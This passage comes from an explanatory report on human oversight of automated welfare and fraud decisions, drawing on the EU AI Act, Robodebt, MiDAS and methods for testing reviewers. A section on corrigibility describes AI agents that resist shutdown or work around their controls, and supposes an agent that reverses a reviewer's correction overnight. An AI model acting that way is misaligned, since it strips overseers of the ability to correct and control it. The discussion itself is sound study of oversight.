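| Reverse it afterwards | A command that restarts the benefit and pays the arrears | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) |
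| Carry the correction to every record and body that received the output | A list of who received each flag | GDPR, Articles 16 and 19 |
| Repair the cause in the data, rules or model | A record of the data and model version behind each flag | AI Act, Articles 20 and 26 |

The power to override or reverse in Article 14(4)(d) covers only the model's output. If a reviewer withdraws a flag in the model's software but the payment system never receives the change, a benefit suspended because of that flag stays suspended. The software company can supply the override function, but the city has to connect it to the payment system.

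The GDPR lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. The organisation must then tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This works well for the outdated 20 hours in the recipient's file but less well for the flag. In its *Nowak* judgment of 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that an exam candidate can't use this right to correct wrong answers, because the script accurately records what he wrote. The city could likewise argue that a risk score of 0.73 accurately records what the model calculated. The city would do better to mark the flag as withdrawn wherever it appears.

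The model itself is an easily forgotten recipient. If the city records a wrongful suspension as a confirmed irregularity and the software company later trains the model on that record, the model will learn to flag more people like her.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the AI Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and to inform deployers. A deployer that has to suspend a risky system under Article 26 must also report the problem. Neither article requires anyone to reopen decisions the system has already influenced, so an organisation could comply with both without remedying past harm. Article 26 also sets a minimum of only six months for keeping logs, but a city that discovers a fault after a year may need older logs to find the people it affected.

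### What a stop button stops

The stop function in Article 14(4)(e) must bring a system to a halt "in a safe state", and what is safe depends on what the system does. If the city's stop button halted the whole payment run, 40,000 people would go unpaid. A safe state here means that payments continue and no new flag takes effect.

Stopping the system also does not undo its effects. If the model has caused 300 suspensions by the time someone presses the button, those 300 people still have no money, and the city has to reverse each suspension separately. The button mainly gives the city time to find the fault. Any reviewer should therefore be able to press it, but restarting the system should require the agreement of someone who has seen the repair.

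### Corrigible outputs and corrigible agents

AI researchers also use "corrigible" in a different sense, which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) apply in *Corrigibility* to an AI agent that cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down. They worry that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal once switched off. They want an agent that tolerates shutdown, doesn't deceive or manipulate its developers, keeps the shutdown mechanism working, and preserves these properties in any new system it builds.

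"Corrigibility" considers making an agent value being shut down and continuing to run equally, so that it has no reason to stop someone from pressing its shutdown button. But such an agent also has no reason to keep the button working, and the paper leaves this problem unsolved. Current agents generally accept correction, although some have been documented working around the controls on them.

An AI system that doesn't resist correction can still produce outputs that are hard to correct or effects that are hard to undo. The city's fraud model has no goals and can't resist anything, but its outputs are hard to correct if nobody knows which departments received them. An agent that obeys every instruction may already have sent money to an account from which nobody can recover it.

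When an AI agent carries out decisions, a reviewer's correction can fail even if the agent isn't defying anyone. Suppose a reviewer restores a benefit, and overnight the city's agent finds the same conflicting records and suspends it again. Under paragraph 103 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, which Amoroso quotes, human oversight should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and is responsive to its human operator. For the city, the constraint belongs in the payment system, which should reject any suspension that lacks a reviewer's approval. Responsiveness means that the agent treats a reviewer's decision as settled until new evidence arrives.

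### The harder the effect is to undo, the earlier the check

Proportionate oversight depends partly on whether an output's effects can be reversed. A person can safely check the output later if an authority can fully undo its effects. Otherwise, the check has to come first, because a later correction can establish that the harm was a mistake but cannot fully undo it.

Suppose an output is wrong with probability *p*. Acting on a wrong output causes harm *H* that no later correction removes, and waiting for a check causes harm *D* when the output is right. If the check works, waiting is better whenever *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. For the city's flags, *p* is 0.76, so waiting is better unless the harm from delay is more than about three times the lasting harm. At an error rate of 1%, waiting is still better if the lasting harm is more than 99 times the harm from delay, as it easily could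 be for a deportation.

| Wrong output leads to | What the authority can restore | What it can't restore | When a human has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended payment | The money, with interest | A lost home | Before the payment stops |
| A missed medical treatment | A later appointment | Health lost in the meantime | Before a refusal takes effect, and quickly |
| A detention | Freedom from then on, and compensation | The days in custody | Before the arrest, or within hours in an emergency |
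| A deportation | Sometimes the right to return | Safety, if the person comes to harm abroad | Before removal, with time for an appeal |

The harm from a suspended payment becomes harder to undo with time. Paying the withheld money on the first day repairs nearly everything, but after six weeks the recipient's landlord may have started eviction proceedings. In 2021, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers called for arrangements to protect vulnerable people from serious or irreparable harm in AI-enabled social services. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Committee of Ministers adopts declaration on AI-enabled social services* gives extreme poverty and homelessness as examples of such harm.

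In medicine, delay may cause irreversible harm. If a hospital requires a doctor to confirm every urgent alert before anyone responds, patients whom the alert would have saved could die. The hospital should let urgent alerts summon help at once, but require a doctor's decision before the system moves anyone down the queue.

Detention and deportation leave less room for such arrangements. Nobody can give back time spent in detention, which is why the European Convention on Human Rights entitles detained people to a speedy court review as well as compensation for unlawful detention. If a person has an arguable claim that removal would expose them to torture or similar treatment, the European Court of Human Rights requires an appeal that automatically halts the removal, because an appeal from abroad would come too late.

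Under *Article 7* of the AI Act, before adding a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must consider, among other criteria, whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". Outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights never count as such. This rule is blunt, because it treats a payment made one day late the same way as a deportation. But it rules out the argument that a benefits office can act first because it can always pay the money back.

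### Robodebt: how Australia calculated the debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a thorough test of that argument. It wasn't technically an AI system, as a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes. It automated a simple calculation that was wrong.

Australian law based each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's income, so recipients had to report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office's data covered longer periods. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment approving the first class action settlement, Murphy (2021) explains that the system spread a person's recorded pay evenly over the fortnights and treated any excess over the reported income as a sign of overpayment.

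For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would treat her as earning A$500 in every fortnight of the year. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rate), the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, even though she owed nothing.

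The recipient got an automatic letter requesting that she confirm or update her income. If she didn't reply, or sent too little evidence, the system treated the average as correct and issued a debt notice. The government could then take the money from her tax refund or bank account, and it also used private debt collectors. Many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier.

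### The checks that disappeared and the checks that failed

Before Robodebt, compliance officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The Australian legal magazine LSJ reports that by late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Officers had seldom used averaging before the scheme, and usually only with the recipient's agreement.

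The EDPS reports that performance targets discouraged staff from reviewing the notices properly. People who tried to correct a debt themselves also struggled. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that gave no reasons and, for certain periods, no phone number. The department hired temporary staff without the expertise to handle the enquiries, and there was evidence that it refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements.

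Recipients needed someone who would obtain their real fortnightly figures, or drop the case if those figures were unavailable. An officer who applied averaging to every file would have raised the same invalid debts as the automated system, though more slowly. The lawyer quoted by IDM is therefore only partly right to sum up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

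Outside checks failed as well. Before Cabinet approved the scheme in March 2015, the department responsible for social policy had advised that averaging was unlawful, but the proposal Cabinet saw did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in that department while preparing the proposal. It found that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The Commission found that the other four people it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

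By the end of May 2017, about 29 tribunal decisions had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone. It conceded only in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. In a test case, *Amato*, it consented to a declaration that the debt was invalid. In 2021 Murphy made a similar declaration covering the whole class action.

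### What the refunds and settlements repaired

According to Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaired the damage in three stages.

| Repair | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and cancelled debts, from 2020 | The A$751 million, and the debts nobody had paid | Interest, other losses, distress |
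| First settlement of A$112 million, paid in 2022 | In effect, interest on the money taken | People who had paid nothing, and about 202,000 others in the class action |
| Second settlement, with A$475 million in compensation, approved in June 2026 | Financial loss, distress, injury and some claims by bereaved relatives | Losses above the caps, and people who did not register in time |

Most of the 202,000 had debts that officials had calculated, or later recalculated, from their actual payslips and bank statements. Murphy thought their claims would probably fail, but the settlement still bound them.

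The refunds worked best. By the time of the first settlement, the government had returned A$707.9 million, 94% of what it had collected. It could do this quickly because it searched its own records and wrote to the people concerned.

Refunding a debt did not undo the harm it had caused. Some people took out loans or drained their pension savings to pay, as Information Age reports. Others went without food, and some took their own lives. The second settlement followed because the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers did not have when they agreed to the first. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) capped compensation at A$20,000 for distress linked to a financial loss and A$50,000 for personal injury, and warned that people might receive less than they had lost.

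People also had to register, and about 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 affected did so, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Some registration was unavoidable, because no government database shows who lost a flat or fell ill. But the settlement also offered a fixed sum, proposed at A$750 to A$1,750, to people the government had wrongly taken money from. The government had already identified most of them for their refunds, so it could probably have paid them without making them register.

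Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, states that individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, so someone who received a wrong debt notice in 2016 may wait twelve years for payment.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which would have limited the damage early. The first was that staff should not start or continue to recover a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it. The second was that the agency should have a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise wider legal issues and bringing them to senior officials. If both had been in place, the 29 tribunal decisions might have stopped the scheme in 2017.

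### MiDAS: Michigan's automated fraud findings

The US state of Michigan had made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system that its unemployment agency introduced in October 2013. MiDAS could spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks, which made honest claims look false. It gave people ten days to answer a questionnaire and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. The penalties reached four times the benefit.

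The agency later re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review put the error rate at 85% for fully automated findings and 44% for findings that involved staff. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped, but 44% is still a very high error rate for a process that involved people. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to settle a class action for another $20 million. By then, some of the people it had accused had gone bankrupt.

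### Correcting a whole class of cases

Both schemes repeated one error thousands of times, which made the wrong decisions fairly easy to find once someone looked for them. The city can look for repeated errors too. Suppose its income data record an annual holiday payment as monthly income, and this error causes 200 of the 380 wrongful suspensions.

At the objection and success rates assumed earlier, only 16 of these people would get their benefits back if the city waited for complaints. The city could reach nearly all of them by searching its records for everyone whose income includes a holiday payment. Even if the search missed one in ten, it would find 180 people.

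The correction has five steps:

1. **Find the common cause.** Staff record the reason for every override and every successful objection. When two cases point to the same data source, someone checks the source itself.
2. **Search for everyone affected.** The search covers earlier years and people whose flags reviewers cleared, as well as current suspensions.
3. **Restore.** The city restarts the payments, pays the arrears and covers late fees that the suspension caused.
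4. **Notify.** It writes to the people concerned, explains the mistake, and tells every department or company that received the flag.
5. **Retest.** It runs last year's cases again with the repaired data. The faulty flags should disappear, and nearly all of the 480 right ones should remain.

The search will also find people with some other, genuine irregularity in their files, say 30 of 230 suspended recipients. The city should restore all 230 payments first and then review the files, which takes about 230 hours. If the review takes four weeks and the benefit is €200 a week, the 30 receive at most €24,000 they may not be entitled to, and the city can recover part of it. Reviewing the files first would leave the other 200 households without their benefit for those four weeks.

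Repairing the cause saves more work than the search takes. If reviewers catch three quarters of this fault's wrong flags, the same share as for wrong flags overall, the 200 wrongful suspensions imply about 800 wrong flags. Without those, the model would produce 1,200 flags a year, and 480 (40%) would be right, compared with 24% now. Under the city's plan, reviewers would also save about 1,200 hours: 800 on first readings and 400 on second readings and conversations. The saving would be smaller if this fault is harder to spot than most, because the 200 suspensions would then imply fewer wrong flags.

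Wrongful decisions can be corrected as a class only when they share a cause that staff can find in the records. The other 180 wrongful suspensions may each have a different cause, such as a misread letter or a mistaken identity, and an individual objection is still the main way for those people to get a correction.

### When correction is too easy

Reviewers can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. A more accurate system might make 40 mistakes in 1,000 outputs. If a reviewer corrected 30 of them but wrongly changed 5% of the 960 correct outputs, which is 48, the number of mistakes would rise to 58. The city's model is wrong so often that its reviewers do far more good than harm, but that could change if the model improved.

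Counting mistakes is not enough, however, because an override that keeps a benefit running is much easier to undo than one that stops it. The city could therefore let one reviewer restore a payment alone, but require a second person to overturn an output that favours the recipient.

Easy correction can also lead to unequal treatment. Two recipients with the same holiday payment may get different answers because one reviewer is more generous, or because one recipient has a persistent adviser. Requiring a manager to approve every reversal would make the results more uniform but discourage reviewers from correcting anything. A better remedy is to record the reason for each reversal and apply that reason to everyone in the same position, including those who never complained.

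People also need to know when a decision is final. Robodebt reopened benefit payments going back to the 2010–11 tax year, which is partly why recipients could not find the payslips they needed to defend themselves. The Royal Commission recommended restoring a six-year limit on court action to recover such debts. The city could set a shorter limit, perhaps two years, on reopening decisions against a recipient, except in cases of proven fraud. It could still correct its own mistakes in the recipient's favour at any time.

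## Testing the oversight and showing that it works

The city can't tell from the decisions it corrects how many errors its reviewers missed, because a wrongly suspended recipient who never objects looks the same in the records as one who was rightly suspended. To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, someone has to give them cases with known errors and count how many they find.

### From checklists to experiments

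*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places the possible tests on a scale from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist turns Article 14 of the AI Act into items that an auditor could probably tick off in a morning: someone has told the reviewer about overtrust, she has had adequate training, and the system has a stop button.

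A checklist is better at exposing bad oversight than at confirming good oversight. If reviewers have no way to override the system, a checklist is enough to show that the oversight fails. But the Polish employment advisers described earlier had formal authority to override, so they would have passed that item. Adding more items doesn't solve the problem, because no list could cover every relevant skill, shift length and working condition.

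In an experiment, reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether the reviewers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and correct the outputs properly. Researchers can also compare two arrangements, such as two kinds of explanation. Experiments produce direct evidence, but they take time and require people trained in psychology or the study of how humans use computers. A result from a hospital may not hold in a benefits office, and one study seldom settles a design question. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear.

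The city also has options between these two.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of authority, training and controls | An obvious gap | Whether reviewers catch errors |
| Analysis of decision logs | Suspicious patterns, such as decisions made in ten seconds | Whether the decisions were right |
| Second look at a sample of real decisions | How often reviewers go wrong in ordinary work | Errors that the second person also misses |
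| Planted errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Errors that nobody thought of planting |
| Experiment with two randomly assigned groups | Which arrangement leads to better reviews | Whether the result holds in another office |

Most published tools are close to checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, which it divides into controls, such as documents and procedures, and empirical tests. All seven of its checks on human agency and oversight are controls. For technical robustness, five of the seven are tests, including deliberately introducing faults to see how the system copes. The paper lists no equivalent test for the person overseeing the system.

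A recent toolkit for recruitment has the same limit. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to develop guiding questions for providers, but left empirical evaluation for later work.

It is hard to measure reviewers' accuracy in an experiment when nobody can state the right answer. Whether payroll shows 30 hours a week is a fact, but whether it is fair to suspend a parent who misread a form is a judgement, and definitions of fairness conflict. The city can test its reviewers on facts first. For judgements, it could ask several experienced caseworkers which answers are acceptable and leave out the files on which they disagree.

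### What the EDPS checklist and the Spanish guide can measure

The city can assess itself against the EDPS checklist of May 2026. The first part of the checklist applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and the second to systems with operators who can step in. Some items produce a number, but many are yes-or-no questions, such as whether training covers ethical decision-making or whether staff can halt the system without fear of reprisal.

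| Item in the checklist | What the city could record | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | Share of known errors that reviewers catch | How many unknown errors they miss |
| Override frequency | Share of flags that reviewers clear | Whether they cleared the right ones |
| Average reaction time | Minutes from opening a file to deciding | Whether a quick reviewer is skilled or careless |
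| Agreement between operators | Share of files on which two people independently agree | Whether both are wrong |
| Decisions without the system | Accuracy on files with the flag hidden | How the same people do with the flag visible |
| Sample of decision logs | Share of sampled decisions that were wrong | Errors that the auditor also misses |

The EDPS lists error detection and override rates as examples of performance indicators but doesn't set a value for either. An organisation can therefore meet the detection indicator just by measuring it, even if its reviewers catch only one error in twenty.

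The EDPS suggests sampling decisions at a defined rate, for example 10%, and wants the sample to include different types of outcome. If the city's supported reviewers handle 2,000 flags, they clear 1,188, overriding the model, and uphold 812. A 10% sample would contain about 119 cleared flags, of which 5 were wrongly cleared, and 81 upheld flags, of which 38 were wrongly upheld. An auditor who checked only the overrides would find an error rate of 4% and miss the 47% error rate among decisions in which the reviewers agreed with the model.

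Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives more practical advice on creating a test. Its non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025) grew out of a Spanish pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. The guide recommends a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. In one example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range.

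Scoring the correction as well as the rejection makes the test stricter than counting overrides, because it would reveal a reviewer who rejects a wrong flag because she dislikes the model. She gets the right result for a bad reason, and may get the next file wrong.

AESIA also recommends recording, for each case, the action the system proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. Both are needed to calculate an override rate. The guide then lists 32 items of documentation, mostly requirements, manuals and descriptions of procedures, and none of them is a test result. The city could file all 32, including the manual for the forced error mode, without finding out whether its reviewers notice forced errors.

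### Testing the city's reviewers

A test of the city's reviewers has five steps.

1. **State which errors they should catch.** The city's list might include an outdated payroll record, a holiday payment counted as monthly income, two people with merged records, and a letter that explains the discrepancy. It should write the list before the test, so that nobody can later decide that a missed error was never the reviewers' job.
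2. **Plant known errors.** The city takes 100 closed cases that its reviewers haven't seen, 60 with a wrong flag and 40 with a right one. Two experienced caseworkers agree on the answers beforehand, using everything the city later learned about each case.
3. **Count both kinds of mistake.** Suppose the reviewers clear 45 of the 60 wrong flags (75%) and also clear 4 of the 40 right ones (10%). The second figure matters because someone who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors.
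4. **Compare.** The city works out what would have happened if the model had decided alone, and has other reviewers judge the same files without seeing the model's score or reasons.
5. **Repeat.** The EDPS recommends re-evaluating the oversight whenever the system is updated, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. New reviewers, a new screen or a higher caseload are equally good reasons.

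In real work, 76% of the flags are wrong, so a set of 100 flags with the same mix would have only 24 correct ones. The city includes more correct flags because 24 would give only a very rough estimate of how often reviewers reject a correct flag.

AESIA and the EDPS differ on where to introduce deliberate errors. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live operation they could lead to a real mistake. The EDPS checklist includes regularly injecting anomalies, provided this does not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. A separate test is safer, but people who know they are being tested probably read more carefully. The city could put disguised copies of old cases into the ordinary queue, provided that the payment system blocks any action on them. It should tell its reviewers that such cases exist, but not which ones they are.

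Sixty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 45, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 63% to 84%. If they wrongly clear 4 of 40 correct flags, the interval for that error rate runs from about 4% to 23%. To estimate the detection rate to within five percentage points, the city would need almost 290 planted errors.

The total can also hide differences between reviewers. If one reviewer catches 27 of 30 errors and another catches 18, the combined rate is 75%, which doesn't show that the second reviewer needs help. The intervals above assume that each file is an independent trial, which is only roughly true when the same few people read all of them.

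For the comparison, suppose that reviewers who see only the file clear 50 of the 60 wrong flags and 5 of the 40 right ones. The table applies each result to a year's 2,000 flags.

| Who decides | Wrong flags cleared | Right flags upheld | Wrongful suspensions a year | Irregular cases found a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 1,520 | 480 |
| Reviewers with the model's score and reasons | 45 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 380 | 432 |
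| Reviewers with the file only | 50 of 60 | 35 of 40 | about 253 | 420 |

Having reviewers is far better than having none, but in this example they do better when they don't see the model's reasons. This could mean that the reasons anchor them, which would strengthen the case for hiding the reasons at first. But a gap of five files out of 60 could easily be due to chance, so the city should repeat the comparison before it redesigns the screen.

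The last row doesn't represent an office without AI, because the model still chose which 2,000 files people read.

At an hour per file, the main test takes 100 hours, or about 3% of the city's 3,600, and the comparison takes another 100. The plan for second readings and conversations already uses all the available time, so the city has to free up these hours, for example by repairing the holiday-payment error, which would save about 1,200 hours.

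### Sensitivity and willingness to override

The two rates from the test can be combined in different ways to measure different things. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, distinguishes between how well someone can tell a signal from noise and how readily she reports one. In a 2024 article, Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

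Here, the signal is an error by the model. The hit rate is the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn, and the false alarm rate is the share of right flags that they overturn. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the city's reviewers, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.10) about −1.28, so d′ is about 1.96. Someone who overturned flags at random would have equal rates and a d′ of zero.

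A reviewer who overturned 90% of wrong flags and 25% of right ones would also have a d′ of 1.96. She would be no better at telling the two apart, but she would give recipients the benefit of the doubt more often. Over a year, her approach would reduce wrongful suspensions from 380 to 152 and increase the number of irregular cases wrongly cleared from 48 to 120. This would prevent about three wrongful suspensions for each additional irregular case missed. If the city finds this trade-off acceptable, it may only have to change its instructions, for example by telling reviewers to clear a flag when in doubt. To raise d′, it has to give reviewers better information, more time or better training.

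The measure relies on assumptions about how evidence is distributed that may not fit a benefits office, and it doesn't weigh the two kinds of mistake by the harm they do. It also gives no usable value when either rate is 0% or 100%. The unsupported reviewers described earlier caught half of the wrong flags and rejected no right ones, so the formula would give them an infinite d′, even though they leave twice as many people wrongly suspended as the supported group. Testers usually adjust such rates slightly, but the city should always report the counts next to d′.

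### Why an override rate means nothing alone

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect because the software already logs it, but nobody can interpret it without knowing how often the system is wrong.

| The city's reviewers | Override rate | Wrong flags cleared (of 1,520) | Right flags wrongly cleared (of 480) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 76% | 1,520 | 0 |
| Supported | 59% | 1,140 | 48 |
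| Overturning flags at random | 59% | 903 | 285 |
| Rarely overturning anything | 5% | At most 100 | At least 0 |

If reviewers overturn 5% of flags, they overturn 100 a year. Even if all 100 reversals are correct, 1,420 people with no irregularity still lose their benefits, so the reviewers are rubber-stamping the model's decisions.

If a system is right 98% of the time, reviewers who change 5% of its outputs are changing too many. Among 2,000 outputs, 40 would be wrong. Reviewers who changed 100 would replace at least 60 right outputs with wrong ones, so the number of mistakes would rise from 40 to at least 60.

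A plausible override rate doesn't prove much either. Reviewers who overturned 59% of flags at random would match the supported group's rate but leave 617 people wrongly suspended instead of 380. And if a manager made 59% a target, reviewers could meet it without reading any files.

The rate is more useful as a warning sign. If it falls from 59% to 40% within a few months and nobody has changed the model, somebody should check whether the reviewers are tired, under pressure or new. A fall after an update may just mean the model has improved.

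The rate at which people follow an AI system's recommendations is hard to interpret. Spanish police, for example, use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS concludes that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement is.

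Suppose officers assess 1,000 cases and change the tool's grade in 50. If the tool graded exactly those 50 wrongly, the officers corrected every error and changed no correct grades. If it graded 200 wrongly, they caught at most a quarter of its errors. If it graded only 10 wrongly, at least 40 of their changes replaced a correct grade with a wrong one. The officers agreed with the tool in 95% of cases in all three scenarios, so that figure alone doesn't show whether the oversight worked.

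Suppose officers agree with the tool's grade in 95% of cases when they can see it. An auditor could learn more by giving them past files without the grade. If they still reach the same grade as the tool in 95% of cases, they probably agree with it on the merits. If they reach it in only 70%, seeing the grade appears to change the answer in about 25 cases out of 100. The test measures the tool's influence, which may improve decisions.

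Accuracy is harder to establish because VioGén makes a forecast. When police protect a woman the tool graded high-risk and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the grade was wrong or the protection worked. The auditor should also count raised and lowered grades separately, since wrongly lowering a grade can leave someone without protection.

### How courts and regulators judge human involvement

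A court or regulator usually has to judge the oversight afterwards, from whatever evidence the organisation kept. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that these were not solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a specialist team had investigated and two employees had to agree to each deactivation. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

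The appeal court disagreed and held that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person before the decision. On the same day, in the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain automated processes that included fraud probability scores.

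Uber lost this point for lack of evidence, so the ruling doesn't establish that its employees never corrected the software. For the city, the ruling means that a rule requiring two signatures is weak evidence of oversight without proof of what the two people did. The later SCHUFA judgment also did not treat a formal human decision as conclusive.

Data protection authorities apply similar criteria. In 2025, the Dutch authority consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention, which covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority warns that time pressure or an unclear interface can undermine a review that looks adequate on paper. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation alongside other relevant factors, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with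 the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the ICO may regard their decisions as solely automated.

This rightly combines the agreement rate with other evidence. In its audit material, the ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", which means deliberately feeding in misleading data to check that reviewers disagree when they should, much like AESIA's forced error test. The ICO has been revising its guidance to reflect the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so British organisations should check which version is current.

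The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine people as well as software. Auditors should check how much operators rely on the system, whether they form a view before seeing its output, whether the interface gives them enough information and time, and whether the organisation encourages them to challenge the system. Interviews with reviewers can also reveal problems that don't appear in the logs, such as a ban on overriding the system.

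### The records a deployer needs

Langer and colleagues warn that audits often depend on justifications written afterwards, when an organisation can present almost any arrangement as the best possible one. Dated records make this harder. To make its case, the city should keep:

- the list of errors that reviewers should catch, and the pass mark it set before the test;
- the test files, the agreed answers and all the results, including the bad ones;
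- for each real case, the model's output, the reviewer's decision, her reasons and the records she opened;
- the time spent on each file and the number of files per reviewer per day;
- each reviewer's training, qualifications and written authority to override;
- the dates of changes to the model, its threshold or the screen, with the retest that followed;
- what the city did about each weakness that a test revealed.

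The last of these is probably the most persuasive. A city that found a detection rate of 50%, reduced the caseload and then measured 75% has better evidence than one that reports 90% from a single test and can't explain how it chose the files.

Such records also put the reviewers under surveillance. If managers use detection rates to discipline individuals, staff will hunt for planted cases and hurry through the rest. The EDPS wants failures to trigger a review of the whole system to find root causes, without scapegoating. The city could show individual results only to the reviewer and her trainer, and give managers the combined figures.

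### No pass mark, standard or guidelines yet

Nobody has set an agreed pass mark for human oversight. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers have to catch, and neither do the EDPS or AESIA. A single figure is unlikely to suit every system, because missing a quarter of cases is harmless when filtering spam but not when detecting tumours.

The city can set its own mark based on the harm it is willing to accept. If it decides that 304 wrongful suspensions a year is the most it could defend, reviewers must catch at least 80% of the 1,520 wrong flags. If they caught 45 out of 60 in a test, the city couldn't tell whether they meet that mark, because the interval runs from 63% to 84%. They would have to catch 55 of the 60 to put the whole interval above 80%. The city also has to justify the limit of 304, a political decision that its council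 should make openly.

A European standard might eventually supply a common method. Once the European Commission accepts a standard as "harmonised" and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing these standards for the AI Act, but the one on human oversight was still unfinished in early December 2026.

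The European standard for human oversight, still a draft, has also changed number, which can mislead anyone relying on older documents. AESIA refers readers to prEN 18229-1 for logging, transparency and human oversight ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), prEN 18229-1 now covers logging. Human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards body, published in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

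The new draft has a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness of it. This is promising, because Article 14 requires only that reviewers can remain aware of the bias. The draft also covers reaction times, overload, and the independence of people who check biometric matches. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it will probably help the software company more than the manager of the city's reviewers.

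The public comment period in Germany ended on 7 October, according to DIN. Nannini and colleagues reported in April that the standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and had allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive vote. That timetable looks tight for a draft still open to comments in October. A separate international draft, listed as ISO/IEC 42105 in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open to comments until February 2026. It offers guidance, and following it wouldn't by itself create a presumption that a provider complies with the AI Act.

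The Commission's guidelines on the high-risk requirements don't appear to have been published either. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on both subjects as planned for 2026, along with a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment.

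It matters who writes the standards because the standards will decide much of what counts as adequate oversight in practice. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. The Ombudsman also describes a complaint about the range of experts on the committee that writes the AI standards. The complainant had asked for access to information about the experts' affiliations and argued that standard-setting must respect transparency and the right to participate.

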